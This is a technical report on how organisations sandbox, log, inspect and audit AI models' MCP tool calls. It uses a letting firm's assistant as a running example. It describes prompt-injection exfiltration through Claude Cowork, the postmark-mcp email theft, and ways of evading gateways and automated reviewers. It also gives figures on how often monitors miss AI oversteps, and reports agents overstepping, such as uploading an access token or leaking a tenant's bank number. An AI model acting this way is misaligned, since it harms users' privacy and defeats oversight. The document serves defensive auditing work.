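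Sandboxing can stop an attack that nobody recognises, but only if someone has drawn the boundary correctly. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an outsider's key to that service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the outsider's account. The sandbox had checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the credential issued to the user's session.

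Sandboxes also don't cover much of what MCP does. In Claude Cowork, local MCP servers now run outside the sandbox, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. Remote servers are always outside it. If the letting firm's assistant sends the leases through the email server, the call uses an approved connection for its normal purpose, so a sandbox on the manager's computer won't stop it. The 84% figure comes from programmers using a coding agent, where permission prompts are largely about shell commands. An office that mostly uses email and document servers should expect a much smaller reduction.

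### Choosing a check for each action

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each call | Mistakes that only the user could recognise, such as the wrong tenant | Seconds per call, and attention that fades | Most dangerous calls, once prompts are routine |
| Standing rules | Every call that a "never" rule covers | Thought in advance; some useful calls blocked | Harmful calls inside an allowed class, and whatever "ask" sends back to the user |
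| Automated review | Most clearly dangerous calls, however long the session | Extra computing and occasional wrong blocks | Calls that the user seems to have authorised |
| Sandboxing | Any attempt to cross the boundary | Set-up, and tools that fail inside it | Damage within the boundary, and calls through approved connections |

Asking the user before a reversible action usually wastes their attention. The assistant can edit a document or write a draft in a sandbox or under automated review, as long as the firm keeps earlier versions to restore. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. Sending private data is never reversible, because the sender of an email, for example, can't delete the recipient's copy.

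Irreversible actions justify a full prompt, and the user is more likely to read it if prompts are rare. Automated review should run first, so the person is not the only safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a production design in which a person must approve an exact version of the plan, and later an exact version of the code, before an agent can continue. A person also controls the final release, and agents have no authority of their own over payment logic or changes to live data.

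In unattended runs, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so an "ask" rule has to block the action. The sandbox and account permissions must limit what the agent can do, and "never" rules and automated review should restrict it further. Claude Code ends an unattended run after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, which stops an agent from trying one route after another. An irreversible step should wait in a queue until someone can review it.

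The letting firm's drafts already work this way. The assistant can write them overnight, and a bad one does no harm outside the firm while it sits in the mailbox. When the manager opens a draft, the recipients, text and any attachment are on the screen, and the email doesn't go out until the manager presses "send".

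## Choosing where to observe tool traffic

A host can record that the manager clicked "allow" or set a standing rule, but that record doesn't show what the assistant then sent or what the server returned. The missing information matters more as automated review replaces approval prompts, because nobody looks at most calls when they happen. If a tenant complains in June about an email from March, the firm needs a copy of the tool call and its result.

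The NSA reported in May 2026 that many MCP implementations omit logging or record only minimal operational metadata, because the specification leaves audit requirements to developers. In one case it describes, attackers ran their own commands through the ordinary tools of open-source MCP agents and exposed sensitive server data. The agents did not check whether a tool's inputs made sense in context, and they lacked adequate logs. The NSA recommends validating every input against an expected format and range. A log would have shown investigators what the attackers ran, though it would not have stopped the commands.

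The July revision deprecates the message that servers use to send log entries to the client. Model Context Protocol's debugging guide directs developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring data. It also gives local servers the option of standard error, a separate output channel for diagnostics. An organisation that wants a record therefore has to decide where to make it.

### Seven inspection points

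The lease email passes through several programs on its way to the tenant, and each can keep a different record of it.

| Inspection point | What it shows | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host log | The user's request, the model's output, approvals, and messages to and from every server | What a server does once it has a call | The host's developer, who decides what to log |
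| Wrapper around a local server | Every MCP message to and from that server, and its error output | The conversation, other servers, and the server's own connections and file access | Whoever edits the client's configuration |
| HTTP gateway | Messages between many users and the remote servers behind it | Local servers, and any connection that goes around it | The organisation that runs it |
| Server log | How the tool ran, and perhaps its requests to other services | Whatever the developer left out or falsified | The server's developer or operator |
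| Outgoing network proxy | The outside addresses that programs contact, and the contents if it can decrypt them | The tool call behind a connection, and anything a remote server sends onward | The network's administrator |
| Operating-system monitoring | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one computer | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything on a remote server | The computer's administrator |
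| Outside service's log | What the service did, such as who received an email | The user's request and the tool call | The service's operator |

The host log is the natural place to start, because only the host has the manager's request, the model's output and the approval together. Its quality depends on the product. According to the Model Context Protocol guide, Claude Desktop's log files include connection events, configuration problems, errors and message exchanges. The host also collects what a local server writes to standard error, but it can't do this for a remote server. The letting firm replaced its local document server with a remote one, so it no longer has that record unless the vendor agrees to share its own.

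Coding agents also run shell commands and edit files with built-in tools that don't use MCP. *Agentic / MCP proxy*, a guide from the security software company Wazuh, points out that those actions don't pass through any MCP proxy, so Wazuh collects them through hooks in Claude Code. Operating-system monitoring can record them too, but it produces a long list of files and connections with little to show which request caused them.

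A gateway also misses some traffic, because an employee can connect to a server directly and the gateway won't log it. The NSA recommends regularly scanning the network for unapproved MCP servers. An administrator can also block direct connections so that tool traffic can leave the network only through the gateway.

### What the MCP Inspector shows

The MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing and debugging servers. It connects to a server as a separate client, so it does not show the traffic between an assistant and that server. The current version contains three such clients: a web page, a command-line program and a text interface in the terminal. Model Context Protocol describes them as sharing one core.

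Suppose the letting firm's programmer keeps getting wrong answers from the website's database server. If the programmer opens the Inspector, it starts a second copy of the server and connects to that copy. In the browser version, a small program behind the page "owns the actual MCP connections", according to Model Context Protocol's *Web client*. The programmer can call the search tool through the Inspector and view the MCP messages and server error output from those calls. The coding agent's calls use a different connection to a different copy of the server, so the Inspector can't display the ones that went wrong.

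An older version included a component confusingly named "MCP Proxy". That version's documentation, which appears in Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/inspector*, warned that the component was not a network proxy for intercepting traffic.

The Inspector is still useful for listing a server's tools and trying harmless calls before the firm connects the server. But the assistant may get a different list, since a server can change its tools depending on which optional features a client declares. Developers can switch some of those declarations on and off in the Inspector to see the effect.

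### How a transparent proxy records live traffic

To record the coding agent's own calls, a program has to sit on the connection the agent already uses. The open-source debugging tool mcpsnoop (2026) is a transparent proxy, which passes messages on unchanged and keeps a copy.

The programmer edits the agent's configuration so that the agent starts the mcpsnoop proxy, which then starts the database server. When the agent sends a tool call, the proxy forwards the same bytes to the server and copies them to a separate viewer and a log file. It handles the result the same way. It then matches each result to its call, so it can show how long the call took and which calls are still unanswered.

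Adding the wrapper is itself a trust decision. An agent that ties approval to a content hash should ask the programmer to approve the server again, because a different program now starts first. The wrapper does not restrict the server. mcpsnoop's documentation advises users to wrap only servers they trust and to run any others in a container.

For a remote server, the proxy listens at an address on the programmer's computer and forwards each request. OAuth makes this harder because access tokens are tied to the server's address. A client that connects to the proxy may request a token for the proxy's address, which the real server should reject. For this reason, MCPHawk, a similar recorder, skips remote servers that probably use OAuth unless the user overrides this. Both of the letting firm's servers are now remote and use OAuth, so such a tool would record neither by default.

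A company gateway can solve this by taking part in the authorisation flow, but it then needs the same safeguards for consent and tokens as any other proxy.

MCPHawk can also copy network traffic without changing the client's configuration. This passive capture requires administrator privileges and works only on unencrypted local connections. It can't read traffic encrypted with TLS, which HTTPS uses, so it is little help with a properly secured remote server.

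### The postmark-mcp incident

A transparent proxy accurately copies the messages between client and server, but a malicious email server in September 2025 showed that such a copy can reveal little.

Someone published an MCP server on npm under the name `postmark-mcp`, after Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark had no involvement and had not published an MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The server worked as advertised up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of outgoing emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious packages, confirms that version as the first malicious one.

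Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the package's first version to 15 September and its last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over 15 versions, but those versions came out within three days. The package was no longer on npm by 25 September.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the server's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that guessed that about 300 organisations were using it and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, some of which were probably automated.

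The code Snyk published shows which recipients each record would have contained if the letting firm had used this server to email the tenant at 14 Mill Lane.

| Record | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Tool call from the client | The tenant |
| Request from the server to Postmark | The tenant, with a blind copy to the publisher |
| Server's own log | The tenant |
| Result returned to the client | The tenant |

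The tool had no input field for a blind copy, so no approval prompt could have shown one. The server added the extra recipient after it received the call, then reported success and repeated the tenant's address and the subject line. The host log and a wrapper such as mcpsnoop would have recorded an ordinary email. An HTTP gateway would have recorded nothing, because the server was local.

A network proxy that only checks destinations would have missed the copy as well. The server sent its mail through Postmark's normal interface with the user's own credential, a connection an administrator would have allowed. Postmark's computers then delivered both copies, so the stolen one never crossed the user's network as a separate message. Snyk advised victims to block outgoing connections to the publisher's domain, but that would not have stopped the code Snyk published from stealing mail.

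The email service's own log was the best place to find the copy, and both Koi and Postmark told users to look there. The result of each tool call included Postmark's message identifier, so a firm could find the same message in its record of tool calls and in the email log, then compare the recipients.

An outgoing proxy that decrypted the traffic could also have revealed the extra address, but only if the server program accepted the proxy's certificate. Something must also compare the recipients with those in the tool call, because blind copies are a normal feature of email and the request would not look suspicious by itself.

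Koi found the theft in a third way. Its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour when version 1.0.16 came out. The victims had no check that Postmark had published the package and no review of each new version before it ran. A user who had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code. Deleting the package from npm did not affect copies already installed, so users had to uninstall them and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

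Testing could easily have missed the problem because, in the published code, only the tool for ordinary emails added the copy, not the one for template-based emails.

If the letting firm's current email vendor did the same thing, the request to the email provider would leave from the vendor's network, where the firm can't place a proxy. The firm would have to rely on the provider's log or deny the vendor permission to send mail.

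### Method and name headers

A gateway has to identify a call before it can apply a rule to it. In earlier versions of MCP, the tool's name appeared only in the JSON message in the body of the web request, so the gateway had to read and interpret every message. The July 2026 version also requires the name in a header, one of the labelled lines that precede the body. Besides a header for the protocol version, a call to send an email now includes these two:

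```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
```

A gateway can use these lines to send calls for a slow tool to separate machines, limit how many emails an assistant sends in an hour, or block a tool altogether. Organisations may be able to do this with equipment they already have. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers reports that all major load balancers, which spread requests across several machines, could already route on headers, and that nine of 11 popular rate limiters could use them.

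HTTPS encrypts the headers along with the body, so the gateway still has to decrypt the connection to read them. With the new headers, the gateway doesn't have to interpret the body, but the gateway's operator can still read everything in it.

The Agentic AI Foundation points out that any proxy can now act on a request without shared memory, because each request contains the information the proxy needs. This works for rules about single calls. But a rule such as "no email to strangers after the assistant has read bank details" depends on earlier calls, and the new version no longer has a session identifier to connect them.

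The name header also leaves out the arguments. A gateway that reads only `Mcp-Name` can identify a call to send an email, but not the recipient. Servers can mark particular arguments, such as the region where a database query should run, to be copied into other headers. The Model Context Protocol proposal advises against doing this with passwords or personal information. It also forbids gateways from trusting these values for security decisions, since a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. A gateway that has to check recipients should therefore read the request body.

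### Why the header must match the body

Each request now includes the tool's name in both the header and the body, and the two names could differ. Suppose a gateway allows a temporary employee to search documents but not to send email. A malicious client could put the search tool in the header and the email tool in the body. The gateway would let the request through and log a search, but a server that read only the body would send the email. Before the release, Zavodchik and colleagues warned that attackers could use such conflicts to bypass security controls and evade monitoring.

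Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the request body to compare the headers with the corresponding values in the body. If they differ or a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with a `HeaderMismatch` error.

A prompt injection should not be able to cause a mismatch by itself, because the client copies the tool's name from the body into the header after the model chooses the tool. A faulty or malicious client is a more likely cause, so an administrator should investigate repeated mismatches.

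The gateway depends on the server to make this comparison, which older versions of MCP don't require. A server from pgEdge, which makes database software, checks the headers only on requests that use the new version. The MCP specification therefore recommends that a gateway enforcing rules based on headers check the protocol version first and reject requests that give an older version or none. Rejecting them would cut off older clients that an organisation may still need. The gateway could instead read the body of those requests, as it would have done before July.

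A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a rule against `send_email` won't block a `forward_message` tool that the vendor adds next month.

### Recording or blocking

A wrapper or gateway can copy messages as they pass, or hold each one until it has checked whether to let it through. Many organisations will want some of both, but holding messages is much more likely to disrupt the assistant's work when something goes wrong.

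When MCPHawk wraps a local server, it forwards each message before recording it, so a slow disk doesn't delay the client. But if the recorder crashes between those two steps, the server may run a call that never appears in the record. An organisation that must account for every call could save each one before forwarding it, but calls would then wait for the disk and would stop if it filled up.

Logging tool traffic cannot prevent the harm that the log records. In the `postmark-mcp` case, for example, the email service's log could have revealed the first stolen email only after the publisher had received it.

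Blocking a message early enough can prevent harm. Wazuh's proxy inspects messages in both directions. It can remove secrets from a call's arguments before they reach the server and withhold a result that seems to contain a prompt injection. In the guide's example, a result scores 0.98 for prompt injection against a limit of 0.80, and the model receives a short notice instead of the text. Withholding the result protects the model but does not undo the call. By the time an email server returns a result, the email has already been sent, so a rule about recipients has to apply to the call.

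A scoring system will also make mistakes. It might withhold a security newsletter that quotes an attack and let through an instruction written like an ordinary business email. The NSA still recommends inspecting each tool's output before passing it to the next tool. But in May it judged MCP-aware security proxies to be limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them with sensitive data.

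Inspection also takes time. A server can send progress messages while a tool runs, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers tell proxies not to hold these messages back, because the delay can break live updates. A proxy that checks complete results must hold each one until all of it has arrived, so a long search may look frozen to the user.

The operator of a blocking proxy must decide in advance what happens to traffic if the proxy stops working. A proxy that fails open lets messages through without inspection, which gives an attacker a reason to overload it. One that fails closed stops every tool call and all the work that depends on those tools.

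Even a brief failure can make a tool act twice. When a server streams its reply, it must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, and the July version has no way to resume the stream. Suppose the gateway times out while the email server is sending the lease date. The server should stop as soon as it can, but the email may already have gone, and the client receives no confirmation either way. If the assistant tries again, the tenant may get the message twice. The gateway should not repeat such calls automatically, and someone should check the sent mail before the assistant tries again.

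With eight people, the letting firm probably couldn't maintain a blocking gateway. It can instead keep the host's log and compare it each week with the email provider's record of sent mail. Since the assistant only writes drafts, any sent message that the provider attributes to the email server rather than the manager needs an explanation.

A company with hundreds of employees has better reason to run a gateway. The gateway could record every call and block only those where a wrong approval would do much more harm than a wrong refusal, such as an email with attachments to an address the company has never used. Those calls should fail closed, while lookups of public information can fail open as long as the gateway marks the gap in its record.

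## Auditing a session from its record

The letting firm's weekly comparison with the email provider's log would reveal an email that the assistant should not have sent, but not how the email came about, who allowed it or what private data the assistant had read first. To find that out, someone has to read the record of the whole session, and what they can learn depends on what the host saved at the time.

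### What each entry needs

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An audit of trust decisions needs a few more fields, which the table shows for one call from an invented session. In that session, the assistant writes a letter to a tenant and saves it as a draft.

| Field | Auditor's question | Entry for call 22 |
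|---|---|---|
| Time | What came before and after, and which permissions were in force? | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User | Whose authority did the assistant use? | The office manager, from the verified login |
| Host | Which application and computer sent the call? | `office-assistant` 1.0, on the manager's desktop |
| Server identity and version | Which program received it? | The email server's web address; version 3.1, according to the server |
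| Tool-definition hash | Which description had the model read? | Same as the definition the firm approved |
| Arguments | What did the assistant ask for, and what data left the host? | The tenant's address and the full letter |
| Result or its hash | What did the model receive? | None |
| Trust decision | Why did the host let the call go ahead? | The manager clicked "allow" at 10:42:05 |
| Outcome | Did the call succeed, fail or get blocked? | Connection lost before a reply |

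The host and server names in a session record are weak evidence of identity, because under the Model Context Protocol specification each program supplies its own name. The access token is better evidence of who the user is. The auditor can identify a remote server by the web address whose certificate the client checked, and a local server by its package's content hash. The auditor has only the vendor's claim for a remote server's version number.

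The host can save each result in full or keep only its hash. A hash takes little space and doesn't create another copy of a tenant's lease. If the auditor can get the lease from the file store, they can use the hash to check whether it is the text the model received. But nobody can search a hash for a bank account number, and if someone has edited the lease since, the hash only shows that the text is different.

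A company that switches on standard monitoring may not get most of these fields. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the entry for a tool call should include the tool's name and, where available, its description and a call identifier. The entry omits arguments and results unless someone opts in, because they may contain sensitive information. For live systems where this is a concern, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the entry. They list no field for the trust decision or the definition hash, so the host's developer has to add both.

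### Linking calls without a session

Since the July revision removed sessions, an auditor needs another way to tell which calls belong together. The 2026 specification documents one, which uses trace context, a web standard for following one operation through several programs. The host puts a value called `traceparent` in the request's `_meta` block:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
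}
```

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines the four parts of a `traceparent` value. The first two characters give the format's version. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the operation. The next 16 identify the step that sent the message. The last two are flags, and `01` means the sender may have recorded the step.

When the manager makes a request, the host picks a random trace ID. It gives each tool call a step ID and sends both to the server. The email server records the step ID it received as the parent of its own step, then contacts the email provider with the same trace ID and a new step ID. Anyone who has all the records can put the steps back together as a tree:

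```text
Manager's request                  host
├─ search_documents                host to document server
│  └─ look up the lease            document server to file store
└─ create_draft                    host to email server
   └─ save the draft               email server to email provider
```

Some development kits already passed on trace context before July. The Model Context Protocol proposal fixed the field names because a program that looks for `traceparent` would miss a trace stored under any other name. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a single trace tree should then cover the host, the server and whatever the server calls.

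The letting firm will probably see only the host's part of that tree. The email vendor may not share its records, and the W3C standard allows a service to start a new trace ID for privacy.

A trace is shorter than a session. W3C defines it as the events that follow from a single operation, such as pressing a button. If the manager makes five requests in one conversation, the host may create five traces, so it should save its own conversation identifier with each trace ID.

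Monitoring systems often save money by recording only a sample of traces, perhaps one in 100. That is enough to find out why a server is slow, but an auditor would be missing 99% of the calls. The firm needs to turn sampling off for tool calls.

A trace ID does not prove where a call came from, because any program can copy one. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching IDs to make monitoring data unusable. If two calls share a trace ID but have different verified users, the auditor should investigate before treating them as one operation.

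The field names for MCP monitoring are not yet settled. In April, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* marked all of them as still in development and included a session identifier from older versions of the protocol. By June, OpenTelemetry had moved them to a separate collection. An organisation that keeps records for years should note which version of the names it used.

### A session of 40 calls

On 3 November, the manager asks the assistant to find every lease that expires by the end of January and draft a renewal letter to each tenant. Standing rules let the assistant search the leases and the mailbox. The letters state a new rent, so the manager has set the host to ask before saving each draft. The assistant makes 40 calls in 38 minutes, and a colleague audits them the following week.

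The colleague first reconstructs the sequence. Clocks on different computers can disagree by a few seconds, so the trace is a better guide than the times where it shows that one step led to another. The `id` in each MCP message doesn't help, because the Model Context Protocol specification lets a client reuse an `id` once it has a reply. The connection doesn't help either, since a client may use one connection for several conversations. One operation can also take up two entries, because a server that needs to ask the user something returns an unfinished result, and the client then sends the call again with the answer.

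The colleague then matches each call to a permission that was in force at the time and covered the call's server, tool and arguments. An individual approval covers one call, and only if the arguments sent were the ones the manager saw.

| Calls | Tool | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | `search_documents` | Standing rule for searching the leases |
| 12 | `search_mail` | Standing rule for searching the mailbox |
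| 12 | `create_draft` | Individual approvals |
| 1 (call 23) | `create_draft` | None found |
| 1 (call 38) | `search_mail` | None found, because the rule applies only to the approved definition |

The third step is to compare the tool definitions with the approved versions. The colleague has to use the hashes that the host saved during the session, because the server's current definitions could be misleading. One reason is that the July version lets a client keep a tool list for a period that the server sets, so the model may have been working from an older list. The hashes for 39 calls match. The hash for call 38 is new, and the log records that the host fetched a fresh list from the email server at 10:49, shortly before that call.

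Next, the colleague traces where sensitive data went by listing the private details in each result and searching the arguments of later calls for them. Tenants' names and lease dates went to the email server in the drafts, as the manager intended. But a tenant's bank account number, which the document server returned in call 36, also appears in call 38. This search works well for account numbers, but it would miss a tenant's rent arrears if the model had described them in its own words.

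Finally, the colleague checks for missing entries. The host numbers its entries, so a gap in the numbers would point to a crash or a deletion. A step whose parent is not in the record would also show that an entry is missing. A better check is to compare the host's log with records that other companies keep. The file store lists 14 searches by the assistant's account and the email provider lists 13 new drafts, which both match the host's log.

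### The two unexplained calls

Call 23 saved a draft without its own approval. It has the same arguments and trace ID as call 22 and came four seconds later. Call 22 has no result because the connection failed. After such a failure, the Model Context Protocol changelog requires the client to resend the request under a new `id`. The host did so and relied on the approval the manager had just given for call 22.

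The email provider's list includes two identical drafts to that tenant. The manager remembers deleting one and sending the other, and the provider's log of sent mail contains only one letter. The repeat did no harm, since the vendor received only text it already had. A repeated call to a sending tool would be more serious, so the firm updates the host's settings to require new approval for any repeated call that changes something.

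Call 38 needs action. The vendor had updated `search_mail` during the session to add an optional field for background information. The model filled it with a paragraph from a lease, including the tenant's bank account number, none of which was needed to search the mailbox.

The host compared definitions only at startup, so it passed the new one to the model. It should have compared them every time it received a tool list. The firm withholds `search_mail` until the host makes that check. It then searches its other employees' records for the new hash, to find any other calls made with the changed definition. It asks the vendor to explain the field and delete the text, as their written terms allow, and considers whether it has to tell the tenant.

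The vendor may have added the field to improve its search results, but the firm has to take the same steps either way, because the vendor now holds a tenant's bank details it had no reason to receive.

### What the record cannot establish

The colleague cannot tell from the record why the model put the account number in call 38. The new definition may have prompted the model to do so, an email the model had read earlier may have contained an injected instruction, or the model may have filled in the field just because it was there. If the host saved the model's own explanation, the same process generated that text, and it may not describe what caused the call. Repeating the session would show what the model can do with the same input, but the model might act differently each time.

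A tool call that looks like theft can have a more ordinary cause. Anthropic's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents includes a case in which the model uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness. An auditor who saw only the tool call could not have ruled out an attack.

The record also doesn't cover what happens beyond the inspection point. The firm knows what it sent to the email vendor in call 38, but not whether the vendor stored the text, passed it on or discarded it. The email provider can report what the vendor did in the mailbox, but cannot see what happens on the vendor's own computers.

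The manager's 12 approvals show only that someone at the manager's computer clicked "allow" 12 times. If the host saves the time each prompt appeared, the colleague can find approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the letter, such as call 22, which was approved two seconds after its prompt appeared. A slow approval is harder to interpret, because the manager may have read every line or been away from the computer. If the host also saves the exact text of the prompt, the colleague can judge whether a careful reader would have spotted the problem. To find out whether the manager understood the prompt, the colleague would have to ask, and people's memories of a routine click are not very reliable a week later.

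### How accurate is automated detection?

Companies that make thousands of calls a day cannot audit every session by hand, so they use software to pick out suspicious sessions.

In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for tools that look normal in every call and result but do something harmful in the background. The detector examines the network traffic that a tool produces while it runs, rather than the MCP messages. A proxy on the same computer decrypts web requests, and the system combines these with lower-level traffic into a chronological list of events. A small language model then labels the list as harmless or as a particular type of attack.

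To test the detector, Yuan and colleagues put attack code into real MCP servers without changing how the tools appeared to the user. Their benchmark has 19,961 cases, roughly half of them malicious. The detector's best F1 score was 0.995 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. The detector raised a false alarm on 0.8% of harmless runs.

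Those are excellent results, but they cover only attacks that are visible in network traffic, because Yuan and colleagues kept only attacks that left a pattern they could verify there. The `postmark-mcp` theft was hidden inside a normal request to the email service and would have been much harder to catch, because the detector does not compare requests with tool calls. The detector also could not monitor either of the letting firm's servers, which run on other companies' computers.

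Claude Code's auto mode, which examines the proposed calls themselves, wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real oversteps in Anthropic's March tests. gu-log (2026), a technical blog, reports that the quick check alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of the oversteps, and that adding the slower check raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The tests included only 52 real oversteps, so the full system's true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

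Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found far worse figures, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode missed 115 of them, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%. Because it blocked unauthorised and acceptable actions at almost the same rate, a block in that test was little evidence that an action was unauthorised. Calculated from the published rates, 51 of the missed actions never reached the reviewing model. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks, and Anthropic has since changed auto mode, but the gap between these figures and the earlier ones shows how much an error rate depends on the cases in the test.

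Even the good figures look different when harm is rare. Suppose a company makes 100,000 tool calls a month and ten of them are harmful. If each detector kept the error rates from its test, the company could expect roughly this:

| Detector and test | False alarms a month | Harmful calls caught | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' detector, best result | 800 | 10 of 10 | 1.2% |
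| Auto mode, quick check only | 8,500 | 9 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, both checks | 400 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 19,800 | 2 of 10 | 0.01% |

In the benchmark, almost every alarm from Yuan and colleagues' detector was genuine, because about half the cases were attacks. In this company's traffic, the same detector would raise 80 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes each, checking the alarms would take 133 hours a month, most of one person's job. After seeing so many false alarms, that person might also start to dismiss the real ones, as people do with approval prompts.

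The company can reduce the work by running the detector only on the calls most likely to be harmful. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 calls send data outside the company, and all ten harmful calls are among them. With the same error rates, the detector would raise 16 false alarms and ten real ones. Other kinds of harmful calls, such as deleting a file, would need a different check.

Exact comparisons should come before any of this. They show definitively whether a definition hash has changed, even if most changes turn out to be innocent, and whether a call contains a bank account number that it should not. Those two checks were enough to find call 38. The letting firm could still add a detector, since a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would mean investigating only about one false alarm in every three 40-call sessions.

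## Protecting the inspection system and the people it records

The log that exposed call 38 contains the paragraph the assistant sent to the email vendor, including the tenant's bank account number. The letting firm has asked the vendor to delete that paragraph, but the firm now has an extra copy in the log, which nobody had thought of as sensitive.

The programs that make such records need protection too. An inspection tool may read private messages, hold credentials, start other programs and change messages in transit. An attacker who takes over the tool gains the same powers.

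### The flaw in the MCP Inspector

Older versions of the MCP Inspector ran a small proxy on the developer's computer. When the developer chose a local server on the Inspector's web page, the page sent the proxy a request to start it. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the proxy did not authenticate these requests. Anyone who could get a request to the proxy could start a program on that computer.

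Code from a website may be able to contact programs that listen only on the visitor's own machine, because the browser runs that code locally. Developers often assume that strangers cannot reach such programs. Tenable, which found the flaw in the Inspector, says that visiting a malicious website was enough to compromise a developer's computer completely. The Inspector had more than 38,000 downloads a week.

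The flaw has a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and affects every version before 0.14.1, which the maintainers released on 13 June 2025. That version added a session token and a check on the website each request comes from, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Wiz dates the first report to 26 March, so the fix took 11 weeks.

The current Inspector creates a new token each time it starts, and by default it accepts connections only from the same computer. The old version had no token check. The Model Context Protocol documentation also describes a setting, whose name begins with `DANGEROUSLY`, that turns the check off, so a programmer who uses it removes that protection.

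LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications, models and MCP servers, later had a similar problem. It let users preview an MCP server before saving it, and previewing a local server means starting it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's computer, in versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

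### What a gateway holds

An attacker can gain more from compromising a gateway than one developer's computer because the gateway serves a whole organisation. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that an attacker who controlled a LiteLLM gateway could reach the keys for every model provider, the access tokens for connected MCP servers, and all the prompts and responses that pass through. LiteLLM encrypted the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key was on the same machine.

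The attacker could also change the model's responses so that an agent ran a tool call the model never requested. Automated review may not stop this. In Obsidian's demonstration with Claude Code, the reviewer's messages also passed through the compromised gateway, which altered them. If the gateway writes the only audit record, the attacker can falsify that too.

Obsidian found flaws in LiteLLM that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. LiteLLM did not check which permissions users could give themselves. Version 1.83.14, released on 25 April 2026, completed the fixes.

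Criminals have found other ways to attack gateways. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) reproduces a CISA notice from May about attacks on LiteLLM's database that could expose "the credentials it manages". The gateway had put the sender's text into a database query, and NVD notes that the attacker did not need to log in. In July, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) recorded a flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, that allowed attackers to bypass authentication in the gateway's MCP feature. Some operators also leave their gateways unprotected. The security company Corgea cites a test by Wiz of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, in which 294 (9.6%) accepted the default administrator key or required no authentication.

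Companies that host servers for others concentrate the risk further. In June 2025, GitGuardian, which searches for leaked credentials, found that a server's build process at the hosting service Smithery could read files outside its own folder. One file contained a credential with far more access than the task needed, including access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and the keys that customers sent to them. Smithery completed a fix within two days of the report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

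These cases support the NSA's caution about MCP-aware proxies, which it considers immature. The NSA also describes logs as the backbone of any investigation after a breach, and recommends feeding them into an organisation's existing security monitoring. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice, because the host and the server can each keep a log without a proxy between them.

### Secrets in settings, logs and headers

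Many credentials are exposed before anyone records a tool call. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes MCP tools that kept long-term keys in plain text on the user's disk, often in files that every account on the computer could read.

Developers also publish such files by mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid ones, and PostgreSQL connection strings, which often include a database password, made up 14%. GitGuardian partly blames popular set-up guides that tell users to put keys directly into the configuration. The count leaves out private projects, which are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret.

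An inspection tool can make further copies of secrets. The Inspector puts some secrets in a protected store, but it saves custom web headers as the user typed them, including any keys they contain. It masks secrets when it displays web traffic, but shows MCP messages and server errors exactly as sent. A programmer can export these entries and might paste them into a support ticket. GitGuardian finds that about 28% of leaks begin outside code repositories, such as in chat and ticketing systems, often because somebody is trying to fix an urgent problem.

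Private data can also leak through the July 2026 option to copy marked tool arguments into HTTP headers. If the letting firm's email vendor marked the recipient's address, a request to save a draft would include these lines:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_draft
Mcp-Param-Recipient: zoe@example.com
```

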